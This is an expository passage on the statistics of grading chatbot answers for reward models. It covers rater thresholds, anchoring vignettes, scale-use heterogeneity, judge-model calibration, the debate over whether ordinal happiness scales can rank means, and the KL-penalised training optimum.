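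Win probabilities are easier to correct. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a way to turn the difference between two candidates' scores, estimated from judge models, into the chance that people vote for one of them:

P(people prefer A) = σ(intercept + slope × difference in score)

The slope corrects overconfidence, which thresholds fitted after training can't do by themselves. In a test with 80 prompts, the researchers fitted the two numbers on four fifths of the prompts and predicted human votes on the rest. The log loss was between 0.560 and 0.569 for three ways of computing the scores, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%.

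### A strict rater and a lenient rater

So far, one set of thresholds has served for everyone. Suppose instead that a lenient rater has thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, while a strict rater's thresholds are all one unit higher. They agree completely about the latent reward of every answer and differ only in the grades they attach to it. The strict rater, perhaps a specialist, gets the hard prompts. The ordered logit model gives these mean grades:

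| Prompt | Rater | Latent reward | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Lenient | 1 | 3.70 |
| Hard | Strict | 1 | 3.20 |
| Hard | Strict | 1.5 | 3.45 |

A regression model trained on the pooled grades predicts half a grade less for an answer to a hard prompt than for an equally good answer to an easy one. It also scores the answer in the last row below the one in the first row, although the last-row answer is better. More grades from the same two raters would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them. An ordinal model with shared thresholds makes the same mistake and scores the two equally good answers a full unit apart.

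A reward error that is the same for every answer to a prompt doesn't affect the policy's choice between those answers, but an error tied to features of the answers can. If equations appear mostly in answers to hard prompts, the data can't show whether the prompts or the equations caused the low grades. The reward model may then penalise equations everywhere, and the policy will learn to avoid them. A fixed cut-off for training examples is also unreliable, because a cut-off at 3.5 would keep answers to easy prompts and reject equally good answers to hard ones.

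Mixing the assignments reduces the false gap. If the strict rater grades 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones, the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. With random assignment, it disappears on average, and the difference between raters only adds a little noise. Subtracting each rater's mean grade would also close the gap, but it would do so even if the answers to hard prompts really were worse, so this correction is safe only when all raters see a similar mix of answers.

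### Thresholds and noise for each rater

The cumulative model can include the raters directly, much as OrdRec adapted the scale to each user. For rater j,

P(grade ≤ k) = σ((τ_jk − r) / s_j)

Here r is the latent reward that all raters share, τ_jk is rater j's threshold above grade k, and s_j measures how noisy that rater is. The developer can fix the scale by setting the average threshold and the average of log s_j to zero.

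The noise term changes how much each rater's grades affect the model. The push on the reward is now [P(lower grade) − P(higher grade)] / s_j, so for the same predicted probabilities, a grade from a rater with s_j = 2 pushes the reward half as much as one from an average rater. This is useful if the rater is careless. But a rater who consistently prefers short answers, when most prefer detail, will also look noisy, and the model will discount that rater's preferences too.

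With five grades, each rater has four thresholds and one noise term, so 1,000 raters need 5,000 parameters. A smaller model gives everyone the same spacing between thresholds and adds one number per rater for strictness. It can represent the two raters above exactly, but not someone who avoids both ends of the scale. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) simulate the effect of such habits in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*. The same latent value of 2.5 becomes a grade of 4, 3, 5, 5 or 4 under five different patterns of thresholds. They recommend mixed models, which treat differences between raters as draws from a common distribution. These models pull the estimates for a rater with few grades towards the average, so one odd grade doesn't produce an extreme threshold.

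All of these models need raters to grade some of the same answers. If the strict and lenient raters never grade the same answer, the developer can lower all the strict rater's thresholds by one unit, lower the rewards of all the answers that rater graded by one unit, and get exactly the same predictions. Shared answers rule this out. Two raters don't have to share answers directly if both share some with a third, but each extra rater in the chain adds error.

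In this example, if both raters graded the same 100 answers, the standard error of the one-unit gap would be about 0.26. With 25 answers it would be about 0.52, and the gap would be barely distinguishable from zero. Estimating noise also requires shared answers of different quality, and locating a rater's threshold between 4 and 5 requires some very good answers. A reward model creates some indirect overlap by treating similar answers alike, but this can't help much when strict and lenient raters see entirely different kinds of prompts.

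### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a harder version of this problem, because only the respondent can report on their own health or happiness. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed creating the overlap with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented people.

Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents chose from five options, ranging from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", then used the same options to rate five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

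Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party. Yet 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. An ordinary ordered probit model put China 0.67 units above Mexico, where one unit is the standard deviation of the error. King and colleagues then let the thresholds vary with country, age, sex and education, and used the vignettes to estimate them. This put China 0.36 units below Mexico. The first threshold was 1.06 units lower in China, so people there needed much less influence before they chose "a little say".

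King and colleagues also offered a simpler correction that uses only the order of the ratings. It records whether a person's rating of themselves is below their rating of Moses, equal to it, between their ratings of Moses and the next vignette character, and so on. Five vignettes give eleven possible positions.

A second study checked the vignette correction against an eye-chart test. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, ordered probit found no difference in reported eyesight between the two countries. After correction with the vignettes, Chinese eyesight was estimated to be 0.46 units lower than Slovak eyesight. The eye-chart test, given to half the respondents, also showed worse eyesight in China. This supports the direction of the correction but not its exact size, since the two measures use different units.

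The method needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the same thresholds to rate themselves as to rate the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees each vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error.

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested vignette equivalence and response consistency with data on older people in England. Vignette equivalence implies that the perceived distance between two vignettes doesn't depend on who judges them. To test response consistency, they compared the thresholds from the vignettes with thresholds estimated from objective measures, such as memory tests and walking speed. They rejected both assumptions for mobility and for mental functioning. A weaker test, which compared only the distances between thresholds, didn't reject response consistency for mental functioning.

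For chatbot answers, the equivalent of a vignette is a reference answer that every rater grades. Response consistency is more plausible here, because raters do the same task for the reference answer as for any other. It could still fail if raters recognise the reference answers as a test and grade them more carefully. Vignette equivalence is the bigger worry, since a programmer may spot a bug that another rater misses. A developer can use Bago d'Uva and colleagues' test to check whether programmers and other raters place two reference answers equally far apart.

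*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes this problem with judge models. The researchers used known-correct and known-wrong answers as anchors on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges without the answer key gave them average grades of 3.91 and 2.32, a gap of 1.59. With the key, the gap was 3.30. The researchers therefore let the judges see the key only when grading the anchors. This gives the anchors clear positions but weakens response consistency, because the judges grade the anchors with information they lack for the other answers.

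### Shifting and stretching the scale

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured how people use a slider from 0 to 100. Their main sample was 3,358 online workers in the United States. Besides questions about their own lives, respondents answered 18 calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Half were visual, such as rating how dark a circle was, and half described situations.

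Each respondent's answers were roughly a straight-line function of the average person's. Benjamin and colleagues could therefore describe each respondent with two numbers, a *shifter* that moves all answers up or down and a *stretcher* that spreads them out or squeezes them together. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. About 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so if the average person would rate two states 20 points apart, one respondent might rate them 8 points apart and another 32. Correcting only for how strict each respondent is would leave these differences in spread.

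Measured characteristics such as age, income and education explained only 7% of the variance in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher. This is a problem for methods that predict thresholds from such characteristics, as King and colleagues' model does. For reward models, then, knowing a rater's country or profession is a poor substitute for knowing which rater gave each grade.

Correcting individual answers is also risky. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.38. The natural correction divides by the stretcher, so an estimate near zero produces an absurd result. Benjamin and colleagues instead correct averages, variances and relationships across the whole sample. A reward model needs a similar precaution, which is another reason to pull the estimates for poorly measured raters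 towards the average.

The correction hardly changed a regression of life satisfaction on demographics, but it changed several coefficients in the same regression for anxiety. People used the scale more similarly near the average answer for life satisfaction than near the average for anxiety. Correcting for both scale use and random response error reduced the variance of reported well-being by more than half.

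The two most doubtful assumptions are that calibration questions mean the same thing to everyone, and that people use the scale in the same way for calibration questions as for real ones. The first is more plausible for a question about a grey circle than for one about a story whose missing details people fill in from their own lives. On the second, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question. Circles would therefore be a poor way to calibrate raters of chatbot answers, and real answers on similar topics would be better.

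### Drift

A rater's thresholds can also change over time. New guidelines may reserve a 5 for answers with no errors, which suddenly raises the top threshold. The simplest remedy is to treat the raters under each version of the guidelines as a new set with its own thresholds, and to have some answers graded under both versions.

Raters may also re-centre the scale without being told to. A forum post, *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, gives the example of someone who rates their life 8 out of 10 and then learns from an experience how much better life can be. On the new scale, the old life is more like 8 out of 50. Benjamin and colleagues cite range-frequency theory, a psychological account of such effects, in which a person's rating of an object depends on the range of objects they have seen and how common each kind was.

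For a policy that improves during training, the effect could be large. Suppose its answers start with a latent reward of 1, the raters' thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 3, and the next version of the policy produces answers with a reward of 2:

| How far raters raise their thresholds | Mean grade, old answers | Mean grade, new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.45 | 3.93 |
| Half a unit | 3.45 | 3.70 |
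| One unit | 3.45 | 3.45 |

In the last row, the raters have adjusted completely. A reward model trained on both rounds would learn to give no reward for whatever improved the new answers. A developer can detect this by mixing some old answers into each new batch. If the old answers' grades fall, the raters have become stricter.

Graded comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a change in strictness affects both answers equally and cancels out. But raters can still change how they use the labels for strength of preference. Once all the answers are good, they may start to say "much better" about differences they used to call slight.

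How often to check raters depends on how quickly their habits change. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, about half the variance in the shifter (a rater's strictness) and nearly 90% of the variance in the stretcher (their use of the range) persisted between surveys a median of seven weeks apart. Strictness may therefore need to be remeasured more often than use of the range.

A judge model's strictness can change when its provider replaces one version with another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models grade 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the judges' strictness, by up to 133 points. A school that changed versions between two year groups could have mistaken such a shift for a large decline in students' writing. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect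 four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

### Linking judge models to human grades

Sunkavalli found even larger differences between judges, whose average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant shift in scores doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't reveal this problem. Averaging repeated grades from one judge doesn't fix it, because the average still includes that judge's bias.

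Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Disagreements about particular essays remained. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on those scores.

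The method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* makes this kind of correction with an ordered logit model. It assumes that

judge's latent score = β × human latent reward + γ × features of the answer

P(human grade ≤ k) = σ(α_k − human latent reward)

The α_k are the human thresholds, β corrects for a judge that spreads its scores too widely or too narrowly, and γ accounts for features that the judge weights differently than people do. A narrow spread is common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judge models tend to use only a small part of the scale, and that their grades can change when they grade the same answer again.

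With five grades and no extra features, the developer needs to learn only four thresholds and β from human grades, so the method is practical with very little data. The researchers tested it with six judges on two datasets, one with human grades on five levels and one with human comparisons that included ties. They used 20 to 320 human labels at a time. Averaged over the judges, the corrected predictions had lower cross-entropy, lower calibration error and higher accuracy than the judges' raw probabilities.

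A version that ignored the order of the grades did about as well, so the experiment is better evidence for collecting a few human labels than for using the ordinal model. The researchers prefer the ordinal version because it is simpler and has fewer parameters.

Without features, this correction is a monotone transformation of the judge's latent score, so it can repair the probabilities but can't change which of two answers ranks higher. Correcting the ranking requires γ. When the researchers included features, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, on both datasets. This contradicts the common view that judge models favour length, at least when they are compared with people. These estimates are associations, and a feature missing from the model could account for some of them.

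Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used an older model from educational testing to put judges and people on one scale. They had language models label social media comments for ten aspects of hate speech, using a dataset that 11,143 people had already labelled. Their *many-facet Rasch model* is an adjacent-category model with a term for each rater's strictness:

P(label k) / P(label k − 1) = e^(comment's score − item's difficulty − rater's strictness − τ_k)

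Fixing the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from human data made it possible to estimate each judge's strictness relative to people. A scale fitted to the labels of nine language models alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it placed the most severe items, such as calls for violence and genocide, much further apart.

On three of those items, the models' thresholds were out of order. In an adjacent-category model, this means some middle labels are not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Yet the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for the item on violence. Raters can agree closely while hardly using the middle of a scale, so agreement is weak evidence that all five labels are being used. A cumulative model's thresholds have to stay in order, so it would instead give the unused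 labels very narrow intervals.

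## Whether grades can rank averages

To find out which of two policies writes better answers on average, a developer can fit an ordinal model to the grades and compare the policies' mean latent rewards. Economists have long made similar comparisons with happiness surveys, but some now doubt the method because the order of the two means can depend on the spacing of the latent scale, and many spacings fit the same grades.

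### Bond and Lang's argument

The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that answers like these almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

As in the cumulative model, they treat each label as an interval on a hidden continuous scale, here happiness. They assume, for the sake of argument, that everyone uses the same cutoffs between labels. Three labels need two cutoffs, which an analyst can set at 0 and 1. If happiness is normally distributed within each group, the shares of people choosing each label then determine the group's mean and standard deviation.

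When the standard deviations differ, the two cumulative distributions cross. The group with the wider spread has more people under any level below the crossing point and more people over any level above it. Neither group stochastically dominates the other, so which group has the higher mean depends on how much the differences at each end of the scale count.

Happiness has no agreed unit, so an analyst can stretch part of the scale. Because the cutoffs between labels shift along with people's positions, everyone keeps the same label and the new scale fits the answers exactly as well as the old one. If the group with the lower mean does better at one end of the scale, stretching that end enough will always give it the higher mean.

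The order of the averages stays the same under every increasing transformation only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. A higher mean then shifts the whole distribution upwards. But standard deviations estimated from large samples are practically never equal, and a test that fails to reject equality doesn't prove that the true values are equal.

### Two policies on two scales

Suppose the latent rewards of policy A's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Policy B's are normally distributed with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 1.5, so B is slightly worse on average and less consistent. For simplicity, the raters make no errors, and their thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

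Now replace every latent reward r with e^r and transform the thresholds in the same way, to 0.22, 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48. An answer at 1 was between 0.5 and 1.5, so it got a 4. It is now at 2.72, between 1.65 and 4.48, and still gets a 4. No answer's grade changes, but the order of the means does:

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of r | Mean of e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.067 | 0.242 | 0.383 | 0.242 | 0.067 | 0 | 1.65 |
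| B | 0.193 | 0.228 | 0.259 | 0.192 | 0.129 | −0.2 | 2.52 |

For a normal distribution, the mean of e^r is e^(mean + variance/2), which gives e^0.5 for A and e^0.925 for B. The two distributions cross at 0.4. B has more answers than A above any higher level, and the exponential stretches this part of the scale.

A gentler curve is enough to reverse the order. For scales of the form e^(cr), a formula in Bond and Lang's 2018 empirical appendix makes the transformed means equal when c is twice the difference in the original means divided by the difference in the original variances. Here c is 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32, and any larger value puts B ahead. When c is 0.32, the interval for grade 3 is 1.38 times as wide as the interval for grade 2, and the interval for grade 4 is 1.38 times as wide as the interval for grade 3.

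If the policy with the higher mean also had the wider spread, the developer could reverse the order with −e^(−cr), which stretches the bottom of the scale instead.

### Spacing that comes from the noise

An ordinal model of single answers can estimate the spacing between thresholds only because it assumes that the errors have the same spread at every level of quality. In the example with two policies, the assumption that each policy's answers are normally distributed serves the same purpose.

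Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is r + error. On the exponential scale, the same impression is e^r × e^error. The first version has errors of constant size, and the second has errors that grow in proportion to quality. Each grade has the same probability under both versions, so more grades can't show which one is right.

Equal distances on the usual latent scale are therefore differences that raters detect equally reliably, but they needn't be equally valuable. If every rater notices a spelling mistake but few notice a wrong drug dose, the spelling mistake can lower an answer's latent reward more than the wrong dose does. A developer who averages latent rewards needs a reason, beyond the model's fit, to think that spacing based on the noise in grades matches differences in value.

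### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang applied their argument to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. They rejected equal variances in every case and reversed every finding with an exponential scale.

The closest parallel to a test of two policies is Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered housing vouchers at random to families in poor US neighbourhoods. One group could use the vouchers only in areas with little poverty. In the 2014 version of the paper, this group's estimated mean happiness was 0.60, against 0.44 for families without vouchers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't determine the spacing of the happiness scale. The families without vouchers had a wider spread, 0.79 against 0.63, so an exponential scale with c above about 1.33 gives them the higher mean.

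Rankings of many groups can change even more. Bond and Lang ranked countries by mean happiness using the World Values Survey. Ghana came first on a scale that stretched the top and third from last on one that stretched the bottom. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.156. Great Britain stayed between second and eighth on every scale they tried.

Some of the reversals need extreme scales. Surveys suggest that American women became less happy relative to men between the 1970s and the 2000s. To reverse this finding, Bond and Lang needed a scale on which all the "very happy" people lie between −0.02 and 0 while 5% of the population lies below −250. This scale fits the data as well as any other, as they note, but few people would accept it as a description of happiness.

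### When the sign agrees at every cut-point

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that relabelling the grades can reverse the order of two groups' means only if one group has a larger share of its grades above some cuts in the scale and a smaller share above others. If its share is larger at every cut, it stochastically dominates the other group, and no relabelling can reverse the order.

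| Grade | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 93% | 81% |
| Above 2 | 69% | 58% |
| Above 3 | 31% | 32% |
| Above 4 | 7% | 13% |

A leads at the lower two cuts and B at the upper two, so the developer can reverse their order by changing the steps between grades. With the other steps at 1, the order reverses only if the step from 4 to 5 exceeds about 3.7. In RESCUEicp, surgery was similarly ahead at five cuts and behind at the sixth.

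The same condition works for regressions with many features. An analyst runs a separate yes-or-no regression at each cut. If a feature's coefficient has the same sign in all of them, no increasing relabelling of the grades can reverse the sign of its overall coefficient. Otherwise, some relabelling will. A feature with mixed signs moves some answers up the scale and others down, and a single average effect hides this from the developer, who would probably want to know it.

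Kaiser and Vendrik apply this to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans on average haven't become happier as the country has grown richer. In richer years, fewer people were "very happy" and fewer were "not too happy". The estimated effect of national income on mean happiness changes from negative to positive if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But no set of steps makes the positive effect statistically significant, and the p-value is 0.13 even if "pretty happy" and "very happy" count as equal.

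Bond and Lang did find a significant reversal for the same paradox, because their method also lets happiness vary within each label. An invented survey in their 2014 version shows how much this can matter:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |
| Mean of the fitted normal distribution | −0.18 | −0.14 |

Group 1 has at least as large a share of people above each cutoff as the other group, so no numbering of the grades that keeps their order can give it a lower average. But its fitted latent mean is lower. The model fits the extra "very happy" people by giving Group 1 a wider spread, and because more than half of the group is below the first cutoff, a wider spread lowers the mean.

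Agreement at every cut therefore guarantees the order of the groups' averages however the grades are relabelled, but it doesn't guarantee the order of their latent means. To guarantee that order without assuming a distribution, Bond and Lang need a much stricter condition, which none of the nine findings met. On a three-label scale, the better group must have nobody in the lowest category, the worse group must have nobody in the highest, and the better group's share in the highest must be at least as large as the worse group's share in the middle.

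Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on differences within a label highly speculative, because the answers contain no direct evidence of those differences. This is a fair objection to treating the reversals as findings, but a weaker answer to Bond and Lang, who argue that the original ranking also depends on differences within labels.

### How evenly people use a scale

If any spacing between grades is allowed, many rankings are uncertain, so in practice it matters how uneven people's scales are. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026) and then checked how much of the published literature depends on it.

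They define a *cost*, C, for any set of steps between grades:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation of the steps

The total length of the scale stays fixed. C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. A scale with C = 0.1 is as uneven as one that divides 90% of its length equally among all the steps and adds the other 10% to a single step.

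In an April 2026 survey, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then positioned sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. The sliders started in random positions so that they wouldn't suggest equal spacing. Before the task, respondents had to reproduce a given uneven layout to show that they understood the idea.

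Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187), after correcting for people who moved the sliders only part of the way. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. Roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and few were above 0.5. Age, income and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in C.

People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the sliders with less direct methods:

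| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Compare ordinary answers with those of people told to use equal steps | 0.119 |
| Compare ratings of one's own height with actual height | 0.137 and 0.140 |
| Compare ratings of one's own weight with actual weight | 0.171 and 0.235 |
| Ask directly about the size of each gap | 0.124 |

The methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is good evidence that scale use is only mildly uneven on average. They agree less about where the wide steps are. In the 2025 version of the study, one method suggested wider steps at the bottom of the scale and another at the top. The results can therefore bound how uneven the steps are, but they can't provide corrected grade values.

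By the formula for C, the most even steps that would cancel policy A's lead over policy B in mean grade cover about 11%, 14%, 34% and 42% of the scale. Their C is 0.30, well above the survey average, so A would still lead if graders used the scale in a typical way.

The ranking by latent means is easier to overturn. The latent means were equal when each interval was 1.38 times as wide as the one before, and steps that grow by that factor have a C of only 0.20. At that spacing, A still leads on the mean of the relabelled grades. B catches up on the latent mean because its best answers are far above the top threshold, and a grade of 5 doesn't record how far.

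Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested whether differences within a category matter in practice. For their 2025 version, they asked people for a whole-number rating and then for an exact position within it. Regressions on the two kinds of answer gave nearly identical coefficients. Three other datasets gave similar results, and only 2 of 42 coefficients clearly changed sign. This supports Kaiser and Vendrik for scales with about eleven points, but less strongly for a five-point scale on which 40% of answers get the top grade, because that one category covers so much of the distribution.

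### 73 replicated papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur next reproduced the wellbeing results in 73 papers from leading economics journals, covering 28,522 regression coefficients. Another 24 papers qualified, but their data or code was unavailable. For each coefficient, the researchers searched for the most even set of steps that would reverse its sign.

For about 60% of the coefficients, some set of steps reverses the sign. If C cannot exceed the range they consider plausible, 0.15 to 0.20, the share falls to about 25%. The 2025 version, which covered 72 papers, gave 18% (rounded to 20%) for a limit of 0.15. The share rose mainly because the limit is now higher, reflecting the greater unevenness in the new slider experiment.

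Both shares include many weak effects. About 81% of the coefficients are for control variables that the original papers didn't report, and a coefficient near zero is easy to reverse. Among the main findings that were significant at the 5% level, plausible steps almost never changed the sign. Effects that were large relative to their standard errors were the least likely to reverse, and results from natural experiments were less likely to reverse than others of similar strength.

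Statistical significance was less stable. About 85% of the main findings with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some plausible set of steps. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed below 0.05 under any increasing steps.

The ratio of two effects was less stable still. Economists often divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. This ratio, averaged over the papers that measured both effects, ranged from about −2 to −5 under plausible steps. In a separate analysis of 1.2 million Americans, assuming equal steps, an unemployed person on the median income would need an extra $226,000 a year. With C up to 0.20, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

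The ratio of two effects can change a lot with the spacing between grades, even when neither effect can change sign, because the effects can be concentrated in different parts of the scale. For example, unemployment might mostly make very low ratings more common, while income mostly makes high ones more common. Widening the lower steps would then increase the effect of unemployment relative to that of income. If the effect in the denominator has the same sign at every cut, the overall ratio lies between the smallest and largest ratios at the individual cuts.

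The researchers found similar problems when they reproduced 16 papers that used ordered scales for subjects other than happiness. Allowing the steps on a scale to be any size, they could reverse 56% of coefficients for attitudes to risk, 58% for trust and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same five journals.

### Least squares and ordered models

In 2004, Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that least-squares regression, which treats happiness ratings as numbers, gave coefficients similar to those from ordered logit and probit models. This reassured economists for years, and many researchers have since used least squares because it is easier to interpret.

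The comparison shows that two common methods often agree, which is useful when choosing between them. But it tests only two spacings, one with equal steps between labels and one based on constant noise. A third spacing could produce a reversal that neither shows. Bloem and Oswald (2021) report in *The Analysis of Human Feelings* that Carsten Schröder and Shlomo Yitzhaki later found that the 2004 results don't hold under every increasing transformation.

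The same caution applies when regression and an ordinal model prefer the same policy. Regression prefers policy A to policy B because A has the higher mean grade, 3.00 against 2.84. The normal model also gives A the higher latent mean, but the exponential scale still reverses the order of the latent means.

### Medians

A median avoids part of the problem because it depends only on order. If half of A's answers are above some level, half are still above the transformed level after any increasing transformation. The latent medians of A and B are 0 and −0.2, which become 1 and 0.82 on the exponential scale, so A still has the higher median.

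Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, use this to defend the nine findings. A normal distribution has the same mean and median, so an ordered probit model that allows different spreads already estimates the median. The nine findings therefore hold if they are read as claims about medians. Chen, Oparina and colleagues also estimated the median for the Easterlin paradox without assuming normality or even symmetry, and the paradox remained.

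Medians have two drawbacks for comparing policies. First, the grades may not show which latent median is higher. The median grade is 3 for both A and B, so both latent medians lie between the second and third thresholds. Ranking A's median above B's requires an assumption about how answers are distributed within that interval. The normal model supplies one, so the ranking still depends partly on the model, even though stretching the latent scale doesn't change it.

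The second drawback is that a median ignores how bad the worst answers are. A policy could make a tenth of its answers dangerous without changing its median, if those answers were already below it. Kaiser and Lepinteur prefer to study means because most economic and policy questions are about means. A developer worried about rare failures has an even stronger reason not to rely on the median alone.

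Bloem and Oswald suggest a simpler check, splitting the scale into high and low at cuts near the median to see whether the result holds. Splitting between 2 and 3 puts A ahead, while splitting between 3 and 4 puts B ahead by one point. The disagreement is a useful warning, but with 1,000 grades per policy, B's lead would be well within chance. The gap at the cut between 4 and 5 would be more than four standard errors, so checking every cut gives much clearer evidence that the order depends on spacing.

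### Response times

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, propose using the time people take to answer as extra evidence to help show what happens within a category. People tend to decide faster when their latent state is further from a threshold, so someone who is barely "very happy" may hesitate longer between two labels than someone far above the threshold.

Liu and Netzer confirmed this pattern in an online survey experiment. They also derived conditions under which researchers can use response times to show that one group is happier than another, without assuming a distribution. The evidence supported the assumptions of ordinary ordered models for some common survey questions but not for others.

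In the example with policies A and B, response times could show whether B's 5s include many outstanding answers. The normal model predicts that B's 5s are typically further above the top threshold than A's, so raters should give B's 5s more quickly. If they don't, the developer has reason to doubt the long upper tail that lets B overtake A on the exponential scale.

This method replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that response time depends on distance from the threshold in the same way for both groups. This is harder to satisfy for chatbot answers than for a one-line survey question, because graders spend most of their time reading, and long answers take longer to read whatever their quality. A developer would need to time the decision separately from the reading, or at least compare answers of similar length.

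Judge models that write only a digit don't offer this evidence, because they use the same amount of computation for easy and hard cases. With human raters, the idea could also apply to choices between two answers. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) studies response times in models with two possible responses.

### From surveys to reward models

The assumption of shared thresholds is easier to defend for chatbot evaluations than for surveys. People in a survey each rate their own life, so a group that reports more happiness may just have lower standards. When a survey had at least four labels, Bond and Lang could test whether groups shared the same thresholds, assuming happiness is normally distributed, and they rejected that hypothesis every time. A developer can avoid the problem by having the same raters grade both policies' answers in random order, without telling them which policy wrote each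 answer.

Developers can also collect several grades for the same answer, which separates disagreement among raters from variation among answers. A survey that asks each person once can't do this. Repeated grades give a better estimate of how consistent each policy is, but they don't determine the spacing between grades, because the exponential scale transforms the raters' errors along with everything else.

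Assuming equal spread is no safer for policies than it was for the nine findings. Training may reduce the spread by making a policy more consistent, or increase it by making the policy excellent at some tasks and poor at others. If a developer fits one shared standard deviation to both policies, the ranking looks secure only because equal spread was assumed. Fitting a separate standard deviation for each policy shows whether the latent distributions cross, and where.

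The evidence on scale use applies only loosely to chatbot grading, because it comes mostly from people rating their own lives from 0 to 10, while chatbot raters often use five grades with written definitions. HelpSteer2's top two grades are "mostly helpful" and "perfectly helpful", and the life-satisfaction experiments don't show how far apart raters place them. Kaiser and Vendrik note that people seem to use scales with as few as three options less evenly. A developer could give raters the slider task for the actual grading scale, which would cost little compared with collecting the grades.

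The 25% share depends on the mix of strong and weak effects in economics papers, so it isn't the chance that a comparison of two policies will reverse. More generally, the sign of a strong effect is usually robust, but the relative size of two effects often isn't. For a reward model, that relative size might be how much extra detail makes up for one factual error.

Direct comparisons avoid the spacing problem because they measure only how often A's answer is better than B's. A random answer from A has a higher latent reward than a random answer from B about 54% of the time, and this stays true on the exponential scale. That figure is enough for a developer who cares how often users would prefer A, but one who cares about the average benefit still has to decide how much B's outstanding answers are worth.

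Bond and Lang see one way to make that decision from data, by tying the scale to an outcome that people already value. For chatbot answers, the outcome might be whether a user completes the task or how much time the answer saves. Different outcomes may imply different spacings. If the developer can measure the outcome for every answer, they may no longer need the grades. In Moving to Opportunity, the strongest evidence that moving helped came from direct measures of depression and other psychological problems, not from the happiness question.

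## What the spacing of rewards does in training

The spacing between rewards matters during training as well as in comparisons of finished policies. Training trades off the reward a policy gains against how far it drifts from its starting point, so the size of each reward determines how much drift is worthwhile.

### The penalised optimum

The Llama 2 objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution for each prompt:

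optimal probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Changing β can offset a change in the scale of the rewards, but not uneven spacing between them.

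Suppose a starting policy gives three answers equal probability:

| Rewards | β | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2.34 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

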